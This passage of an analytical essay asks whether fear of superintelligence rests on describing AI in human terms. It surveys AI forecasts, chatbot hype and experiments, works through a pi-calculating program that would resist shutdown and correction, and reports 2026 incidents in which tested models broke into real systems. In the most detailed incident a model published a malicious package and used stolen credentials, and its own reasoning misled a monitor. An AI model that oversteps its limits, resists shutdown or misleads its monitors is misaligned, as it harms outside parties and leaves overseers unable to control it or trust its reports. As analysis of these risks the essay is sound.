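- **Appeals to the future.** Writers presented present failures as problems that research would soon solve. In 1960 an article suggested that AI might help to find a cure for cancer, and in 1964 a contributor was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busiest parts of cities.
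- **Controversy.** Sceptics had their say from the start. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a machine as complex as the brain, built from the vacuum tubes of the time, would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it.

Natale and Ballatore argue that such criticism helped the story survive by keeping the thinking machine in public view. This may well be true, but it makes their theory hard to test. If both enthusiasm and scepticism feed the myth, it is unclear what would weaken it, and even Ji's and Mueller's attacks on it would have to count as support for it. Their evidence does show that specialists told the story too, as does the title of a 1949 book by the technology consultant Edmund Berkeley, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*.

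### Forecasts before conversation

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, while planning a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. LaCroix and colleagues describe it as a provocative label meant to attract attention and funding. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quote McCarthy's own, more academic reason. He wanted "to escape the association with cybernetics", an existing science of control and communication, and to avoid having to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. The two motives are compatible, and a new field needed both funding and independence.

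*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects several of the bold forecasts that soon followed. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, to lead to a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

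These forecasts were badly wrong, but fluent conversation cannot have caused them, because Weizenbaum did not publish ELIZA until 1966. Simon expected far too much even though he knew exactly how his own programs worked.

The idea of superintelligence also dates from before ELIZA's publication. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could design a better one again, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on what the machine can do and doesn't require it to resemble a person.

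For decades this remained a specialists' idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that intelligent machines would supersede human life by 2040, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about a coming "singularity" in 2005, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Talk of superintelligence thus grew out of talk of thinking machines well before the public had capable chatbots.

### Two board games

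In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Observers compared the program both to a human and to something far above one. *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote after the second game that the machine had won "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." According to an article that Bunk republished, Kasparov later said that at its finest the machine "played like a god".

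Neither comparison revealed much about how Deep Blue worked, which was by brute-force search through enormous numbers of possible moves. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* concludes that Deep Blue's victory showed how little intelligence grandmaster chess requires. That conclusion is reasonable, but people tend to draw the same one whenever a machine learns to do something new. Researchers call this the "AI effect", in which a task no longer seems to require intelligence once a machine can do it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, applies the term to critics who hold that current AI is not intelligent at all.

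Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Ji writes that anthropomorphic rhetoric about AI peaked after this match, drawing partly on Bory's *Deep new* (2019). But *Deep new* describes nearly the opposite change. IBM and the media had presented Deep Blue as an obscure, human-like opponent, whereas DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as cooperative, transparent and "un-humanlike".

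DeepMind's researchers did use some mental language. Mitchell quotes David Silver, who led the project, as recalling that it was only towards the end of one game that AlphaGo thought it would win. But the public message emphasised how alien the program was, and this evidently could impress people too. LaCroix and colleagues quote a later New York Times description of AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, as offering "humankind's first glimpse of an awesome new kind of intelligence".

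### From LaMDA to a call for a ban

Chatbots revived the question of how human-like machines are. After Blake Lemoine announced in June 2022 that Google's LaMDA was sentient, people mostly argued about whether a program could have feelings and deserve rights. The affair is a clear example of anthropomorphism, but Lemoine saw LaMDA as a person who needed protection, not as an all-powerful machine to fear.

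ChatGPT, released that November, is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI had been offering closely related models to programmers for months, so public excitement rose much faster than the models' ability did. The main change was in presentation, because anyone could now hold a conversation with the model. But ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so its launch cannot show whether people were reacting to its human-like manner or finding out what language models could do.

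Three public appeals then brought the most dramatic forecasts into ordinary politics. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". That question combines the language of minds with the fear of replacement, much as the critics say.

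The second appeal, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, did not mention minds. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It described superintelligence by its performance, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

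The warnings therefore became more drastic while their wording became less anthropomorphic. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that they don't depend on describing machines in human terms. A short statement drafted to attract many signatures leaves out the signatories' reasons, and some signatories may well have pictured a machine with human motives.

Signing such an appeal did not require believing that AGI was close, either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter. Two months later he told the US Senate that AGI was not that close "despite all of the media hype", as Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) recounts in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

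### Words that promise too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized what he called "wishful mnemonics". In an example Mitchell quotes, a programmer names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name doesn't affect how the program runs, but a reader may assume that the loop understands. McDermott warned that the programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that it carried out some part of understanding.

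Mitchell finds the same fault in the names of tests. When programs scored higher than people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a well-known set of language tasks, headlines reported that a machine had outperformed humans in understanding language. But the test covered only a narrow version of that ability, and programs could sometimes score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

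McDermott worried mainly that researchers would mislead themselves, while LaCroix and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when the words are used outside research. In everyday speech, an agent is someone who has goals, deliberates and can be held responsible, but an AI "agent", as they describe it, is just a language model that uses tools in a loop. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but in practice it often means training a model to score well on a limited measure of what people prefer.

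They describe how such words spread. A research paper introduces a term, and companies adopt it to make their products stand out. Journalists use it because it has become standard, and their headlines attract investment and influence what researchers study next.

McDermott's renaming test is a good way to check how much of a claim depends on its wording. If developers called a chatbot's "reasoning" mode "G0034", models would still solve more mathematical problems with it switched on than off. An "agent" under another name could still delete the wrong files. The human words suggest an inner life that the evidence may not support, but many claims about what these systems can do don't depend on those words.

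Describing AI in human terms doesn't always make it sound better. LaCroix and colleagues object to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, because it suggests a mind with perceptions. One of their examples is the headline "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". The word may well mislead readers about the mechanism, but the headline warns them about a defect and is unlikely to make them trust chatbots more.

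The philosopher Adriana Placani, whom LaCroix and colleagues quote, makes the stronger claim that anthropomorphism is a constitutive part of AI hype, which she defines as the "misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". On this view, wrongly calling a chatbot wise is itself an instance of hype, as well as a cause of it.

This is plausible where the attribution is exaggerated. But it doesn't support the third premise, which is about how the words affect people's expectations, because a false statement can be hype by definition without convincing anyone.

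### Who gains from the story

Some critics think money explains the story better than psychology does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called AGI "purely a marketing term". Belsunces Gonçalves develops the idea under the name "deep hype", meaning promises so grand, and set so far in an undefined future, that nobody can check them in the present. The argument runs roughly as follows:

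1. Venture capitalists invest in companies that have little or no profit, in the hope of enormous returns later.
2. Such companies therefore have to sell a picture of the future.
3. AGI suits this purpose because nobody has settled what it is, what it will be used for or when it will arrive.
4. The promise attracts money, and the size of the investment then makes the promise look more credible.

In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. OpenAI and Microsoft had also reportedly agreed to define AGI, for their own purposes, as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit. Forecasts can also be conveniently vague, so that almost no outcome could contradict them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or much later.

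Some of these promises are easier to check. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. By the standard of Hendrycks and his co-authors, the systems of 2025 had not done so. More importantly, showing that companies profit from a belief does not show that they caused it. Good had no company to promote when he wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses public statements and documents, which cannot show how many people would expect AGI if nobody were selling it.

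Commercial interests have also led companies to play down what computers can do. A Penn State article on early attitudes to computers describes how office workers came to fear that "electronic brains" would replace them. The business-machine industry responded with a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the myth. These companies had good reason to make computers sound dull because they needed offices to buy them, whereas a start-up seeking investment in a machine that does not yet exist benefits from making it sound miraculous.

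ENIAC is an example of both incentives. According to Martin, the dramatic press conference was held partly to answer rival scientists, who thought the machine was a waste of public money, and to win support for its successor. But the War Department also told reporters that ENIAC did not replace original human thought.

The commercial argument is weakest when applied to people who warn about superintelligence without selling it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor. Such people can have other interests, such as their reputations or research funding, and not everyone on their side is disinterested. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company the same year. But the 2025 statement asked governments to ban what the companies were promising, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were not among its first signatories.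 Belsunces Gonçalves argues that fear can attract investment as well as hope does, which may be true of vague warnings, but it is hard to see how a ban would help sales.

People who take the danger seriously usually give a simpler explanation, which is that the machines keep getting better. As early as 1966, the psychologist George Miller noticed in *Thinking machines* that books and articles about minds and machines multiplied "in direct ratio to the complexity of the machines we can construct".

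The history of funding supports this view to some extent. Mitchell describes how enthusiasm collapsed in the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when progress stalled. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. McDermott made his complaint during the first slump, so researchers were still naming programs after human abilities while expectations were low. Human-like vocabulary alone therefore cannot explain why expectations rise and fall.

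Visible progress can also mislead people. Mitchell discusses what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any advance in AI is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

Deep Blue fits this description well, since its chess-playing led to little else. But Mitchell's examples also included people who called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step towards general intelligence, and their judgement looks much better now. Later models built on the same approach can write software and help prove famous conjectures. Readers in 1997 or 2020 could not have told from the phrase "first step" alone which of the two claims to believe.

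### What Ji's tweets can and cannot show

Only Ji tries to connect anthropomorphism and fear using social media data. The study covers about 10,000 tweets that mention ChatGPT, AlphaGo or Deep Blue. Software marked a tweet as anthropomorphic if it used words normally reserved for people, and as threatening if it contained any word from a list of words with threatening connotations. The share of anthropomorphic tweets rose from 15% for AlphaGo to 25% for ChatGPT, and 30% of the ChatGPT tweets were marked as threatening. Ji takes this to suggest that anthropomorphism can make people misjudge these systems.

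Ji does not report how often human-like language and threat occurred in the same tweets. By Ji's percentages, out of 1,000 tweets about ChatGPT, 250 would be anthropomorphic and 300 threatening. If the two features were unrelated, about 75 tweets would have both. But the overlap could also be zero, or it could include all 250 anthropomorphic tweets. Zero overlap would count heavily against Ji's explanation, while complete overlap would be striking evidence of a link.

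The comparison over time is incomplete as well. Ji gives no percentage of threatening tweets for AlphaGo, so fear may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Ji also gives no separate results for Deep Blue, but they would mean little because Twitter launched nine years after the match.

The method also counts much that has nothing to do with superintelligence. One user tweeted that ChatGPT was now giving sermons and that this was where things started to get uncomfortable. The tweet counted as anthropomorphic because of "sermons" and as threatening because of "uncomfortable". The user may just have thought that a machine shouldn't preach.

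Even a large overlap would not establish the cause. Someone who tweets that ChatGPT "writes" better than they do and will take their job has used a human word and expressed a fear, but the fear comes from what the program can do. Job losses were a recurrent theme in the news articles that Ji collected. ChatGPT produces sermons, essays and apologies, while AlphaGo only plays Go, so people would use more human words for ChatGPT even if they had an equally low opinion of both programs' minds.

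### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing only how an AI is described. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They wanted to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, because stories about AI usually combine the two.

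Participants read descriptions of Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short example about a cool breeze entering the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on, lost interest in its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone needed it. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

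All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally they answered questions about Corion's mind and about AI in general. Three of these measured perceived harm on a scale from 1 to 7, for example by asking whether robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations. Three others measured support for bans on advanced AI and related technologies. The results for these two measures were as follows:

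| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher with autonomy | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher with sentience | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | Both, separately | Higher with autonomy; no clear effect of sentience | Lower with sentience; no clear effect of autonomy |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, separately | Higher with autonomy; no clear effect of sentience | No clear effect of either |

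Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three, Experiment 2. A likely explanation is that participants in that experiment assumed that a Corion with feelings was also autonomous. Those who read that it had feelings rated it about 37 points higher for autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100, although the description was only about feelings. When the later experiments specified Corion's autonomy separately, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues suggest the same explanation, with some support from an exploratory analysis.

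Autonomy raised perceived harm, but the effect was small. The increase was about half a point on the seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations, in Experiment 1, and only about 0.1 standard deviations in Experiment 4, the largest experiment. This is modest for such an extreme contrast, since one Corion acted completely independently and the other could not even switch itself on. Autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans in any experiment.

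These results support part of the critics' case. Reading about one imaginary machine with its own goals made people think AI in general was more harmful, so attributing a mental capacity to a machine can increase fear of AI. But the capacity that mattered was self-direction rather than feeling. Most people think ChatGPT has little capacity to feel, and this research suggests that believing it had more would not make them much more afraid.

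This evidence is still far from establishing the third premise. Participants did not talk to Corion, so its fluency did not influence their answers. They rated how harmful AI might be, but did not say whether they expected superintelligence or when. It is also reasonable to consider a machine that abandons its work to pursue its own interests more dangerous than one that waits for instructions, because it would be harder to control. The description therefore gave participants good reason for some of their fear, so the experiments cannot show that anthropomorphism creates unjustified fear.

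Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing robots as autonomous made people feel more threatened and increased support for halting robotics research. Their own results on bans differed, perhaps because a robot with a body is more alarming than an office assistant. In another study they cite, people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one of these. A 2025 study by Allison Chen and colleagues found that portraying language models as machines, tools or companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. This is evidence that wording affects attribution, but the critics also need to show that attribution affects forecasts.

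In a nationally representative survey from 2021, which Pauketat and colleagues cite, 65% of US adults thought that AI might harm future generations. Concern about harm was therefore widespread before ChatGPT, and it rose further by 2023. Over the same period, the share of Americans who believed that some AI was already sentient hardly changed, so a growing belief in AI sentience probably didn't cause the rise in concern.

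### A study that could settle the question

In a better experiment, people would use a real chatbot, and researchers would independently vary how human it seemed and how capable it proved to be. One version could have a name and a warm voice and call itself "I", and the other could give the same information in impersonal text. Half the users of each version would watch it solve problems that defeat most experts, and the other half would see it handle only routine tasks.

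Before and after the session, participants would estimate how likely AI is to outperform people at nearly all mental work within ten years and, separately, how likely it is that people could no longer control such a system. They would also rate the chatbot's understanding, feelings and goals. If the critics are right, the human-like version should raise the forecasts even among people who saw the same performance. If visible progress explains the belief, the difficult problems should raise the forecasts by about the same amount whichever version people used. If both effects appeared, their relative size would be the interesting result.

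The researchers would also have to check whether the chatbot's manner affects forecasts because it leads people to attribute a mind to the chatbot. A friendly voice might instead affect forecasts by putting people in an optimistic mood. The researchers could test this by showing half the participants how the human-like features work, for instance by switching the same model from one personality to another in front of them. If this lowered those participants' ratings of the chatbot's mind but left their forecasts unchanged, the result would count against the critics' explanation.

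Such a study would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

participants in each of the two groups they compare. An effect of 0.3 requires about 175 per group. An effect of 0.1, the size that autonomy had in the largest Corion experiment, requires nearly 1,600 per group, or more than 3,000 people in total.

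It would also help to ask for forecasts that researchers could check within a year, such as how well the next generation of models will do on particular tests. Higher expectations may be accurate, so researchers would need to compare the forecasts with what later happened to learn whether the human-like chatbot had made people less accurate. The results would apply only to ordinary users. Mueller's main targets, computer scientists and policymakers, would need a separate study.

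## Whether fear of AI depends on giving it human motives

In the Corion experiments, people saw AI as more harmful after reading about a machine that acted on its own goals. Mueller thinks specialists who warn of catastrophe picture AI in much the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that their case assumes machines have a self, desires and a will to survive, and that it fails without this assumption. If he is right, more capable AI would not bring a machine revolt any closer, because the machines would have no motive to turn against people.

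Mueller argues that people, not machines, decide what objectives a machine pursues. He accepts that a system can behave in ways its makers did not intend, but he thinks this happens in all institutions and that people notice and correct it. He also holds that only living things have preferences because, unlike a program, an animal has something to lose if it stops functioning.

The charge fits some popular stories well. In *The Matrix*, a supposedly unemotional program interrogates a prisoner and eventually sneers in disgust at humanity. But two of the writers who did most to develop the argument that AI is dangerous had already warned their readers against attributing human motives to it.

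### Bug-eyed monsters

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* with the dangers of anthropomorphism. One of his examples is old science-fiction magazine covers that show a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. They found her attractive and treated that as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

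Yudkowsky thinks people make similar mistakes about AI because they evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains share nearly the same design. But "AI" covers an enormous range of possible designs, and he suggests that two AI systems might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

He also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Participants said firmly that God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God doing one thing at a time. Other participants heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole Earth. They also pictured the computer in human terms, though less strongly.

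This experiment is awkward for Yudkowsky as well as his opponents, because it suggests that people can sincerely reject anthropomorphism and still rely on it. If someone pointed out the magazine artist's mistake, the artist might reply that an advanced insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. An insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, even though the reply sounds like neutral reasoning. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". Mueller could say that people who argue AI is dangerous commit the same fallacy, by starting from a frightening machine that wants to live and then looking for a neutral reason why it would. Checking this requires going through their reasoning and looking for a human motive.

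### A program that calculates pi

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, bases the reasoning on two claims. One, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

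The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy in practice, though he thinks a simple goal, such as calculating pi forever, would be easier to build in than human values.

Bostrom's other claim, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that some things are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, starting from economic theory. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he thought nobody would need to program these aims in, because a destroyed or disabled system makes no further progress towards its goal.

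Omohundro called them "drives", but Bostrom objects to the word because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

An example with invented numbers shows which parts of the argument are assumptions. A company builds a program to calculate digits of pi, which produces a billion digits a day and has enough electricity for ten years, or 3,650 days. On day 50, the company decides to switch it off.

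1. **Assumed:** The program compares its possible actions by the total number of digits each would produce, and takes the one with the highest total.
2. **Assumed:** It can predict the effect of a shutdown and has a way to prevent one, which would use up ten days of computing time.
3. **Derived:** Allowing the shutdown would produce 50 billion digits, and preventing it would produce 3,640 billion. The program prevents it.
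4. **Derived:** More computers would produce more digits, so the program acquires them whenever the gain is greater than the cost.
5. **Derived:** If the company changed the objective to calculating a different number, the program would produce fewer digits of pi. It therefore resists the change too.

None of these steps involves fear, pride or resentment, and the program's own survival is not part of its goal. If a second computer were ready to take over at the same speed, allowing the shutdown would produce 3,650 billion digits and resisting it only 3,640 billion, so the program would allow it. A person with an ordinary will to live would be unlikely to accept death because a replacement could continue their work. Bostrom makes the related point that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

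Mueller's charge therefore misses this version of the argument, in which the will to survive is a conclusion and not a premise. His supporting points don't help much either. People chose the objective in this example, but it still led to behaviour they did not want. Someone who believes that only living things have preferences can call the program's ranking of actions "G0034", as McDermott might have advised, but renaming it won't stop the program from blocking the shutdown.

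But the example depends heavily on the two assumptions that the program can plan around people and that it has a single objective that covers ten years and outweighs everything else. Ordinary software for calculating pi has no representation of its operators and stops when someone pulls the plug. Mueller can reasonably ask why anyone should expect a real system to be like the program in the example.

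The result also depends on what else the program values. Suppose its objective subtracts 4,000 billion digits for overriding a decision by the company. Preventing the shutdown now scores minus 360 billion, so the program lets itself be shut down, although it is just as intelligent as before and still values digits of pi. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the general objection that even if survival helps with one goal, it may not help with an agent's goals taken together.

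People who take the danger seriously could reply that the developers have to set the penalty high enough. A penalty of 1,000 billion would not be enough, because preventing the shutdown would still score 2,640 billion. In this example the penalty has to exceed 3,590 billion, and it would have to be even larger if the program had more electricity or a faster computer.

### Wanting without feeling

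Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea that AI will turn on humanity out of anger at working without pay, because that assumes AI has human emotions. They call the opposite mistake mechanomorphism, which is expecting AI to behave like a runaway lawn mower, without any grasp of what its owner wanted. They argue that a capable AI would know what people wanted but might not act on it. They fear an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of doing something else.

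Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that a machine would never beat him. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by brute force, without any love of chess or wish to prove itself. They conclude that a machine can behave as though it "wants to win", overcoming obstacles and persisting until it succeeds, without having any feelings.

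This is a good answer to the claim that goal-directed behaviour requires life, but Deep Blue gives less support to the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Its programmers gave it the goal of winning at chess, and it never pursued anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect future AI to have "ends of its own" that nobody chose, as a complicated result of its training.

Small examples of this do exist. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. In another case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Mueller's point that objectives come from people therefore needs a qualification. People decide what to reward, but a system can learn to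 pursue something else that happened to earn the reward during training.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts these examples but doubts that they show catastrophe is likely to follow. In his view, Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals with the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for danger also depends on a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

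Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. His example suggests that the argument leaves out the competing values that restrain most people. This is almost the reverse of Mueller's complaint that the argument makes AI too much like a person.

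A defender would answer that developers may fail to give AI those values. Thorstad replies that a small failure would not make an AI dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong values but would not threaten anyone. He also thinks the key-collecting and tomato examples depend on very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

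His point about the size of the failure is strong, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. It shows what a chatbot writes when asked about an obviously monstrous plan, not what it would do many hours into a difficult task.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically with a 2021 theorem intended to show that, in a certain sense, most possible objectives favour keeping options open. Being switched off closes nearly all of them. Thorstad argues that this doesn't establish the catastrophic claim either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it might not help much in predicting what an AI will do. That seems about right. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to watch for such behaviour, but estimating how likely it is requires further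 facts about how developers build the system.

Experts are divided on whether advanced AI would develop drives of its own. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Of these, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, and 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. Most respondents had either never heard of the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it.

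Field also reports average agreement by profession, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The three groups differed only a little about whether AI would develop something like a will to survive, but much more about whether people could switch it off anyway. The survey was small, with a response rate of about 10% and only around ten safety researchers, so the averages are rough. But they suggest that much of the disagreement is about control rather than whether machines will have human-like motives.

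### Break-ins during tests

In his December 2025 article, Mueller also wrote that no such behaviour had appeared in AI products. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported that their models had entered other organisations' real systems during security tests.

In most of these cases, human error gave the models access to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a May test run by Irregular, a testing company that Anthropic and Meta also used. OpenAI's models instead reached the internet on their own, through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Fortune (2026), they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying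 to cheat on a test.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. They did in fact have internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It tried to obtain money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email service with fewer sign-up requirements. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged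 to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing such a package on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In July Anthropic treated the break-ins mainly as an operational failure and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the model from particular points in the record with different evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although it mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning, and it stopped only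 when the evidence was unmistakable.

The September assessment covers four incidents, including one that Anthropic had missed in July. It calls the models' behaviour misaligned and names two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also reports that the models kept to their assigned task, never tried to hide what they were doing, and showed no sign of goals beyond the task. These findings do not apply to a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

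The finding that Mythos 5 carried on despite clearer evidence doesn't depend on the word "reckless", though a critic might suspect Anthropic of anthropomorphizing its own product by using a human word. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the same incidents.

### What each side can claim

Much of this record supports Mueller. People told the models to attack something, and people left the connection open. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, no model tried to preserve itself or pursue ambitions of its own. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Anthropic's tests suggest that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it examined closely. These cases therefore don't refute his statement about products.

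The other side can claim that serious misbehaviour didn't require human motives. Mythos 5 looked for money and a phone number without being told to, because they would help with its task. This is the kind of reasoning Bostrom described, on a very small scale. But it does not show that the same reasoning would lead an AI to seize power. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it no longer needed a phone number, and it never tried to protect itself. Some models have resisted being shut down in laboratory tests, but researchers disagree about what those results mean.

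The case also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Mythos 5 could state that the action would be wrong in the real world, yet it went ahead despite considerable evidence that it was in the real world. His main objection still holds, because breaking into a security company is much less serious than disempowering humanity.

OpenAI's case is harder for Mueller to explain, since its models got out without anyone leaving a connection open. He could still say, correctly, that the models were pursuing a task people had set, but the program that calculates pi does that too.

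The remaining disagreement is mostly about Mueller's claim that people notice and correct such gaps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that people on opposing sides of the existential risk debate rarely disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

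Anthropic's later tests give Mueller some support, because the harmful behaviour became less common, as he would predict. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake.

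But the problem went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed its own case. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. Anthropic also tested a monitoring system, based on another Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

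## Whether greater intelligence would bring unlimited power

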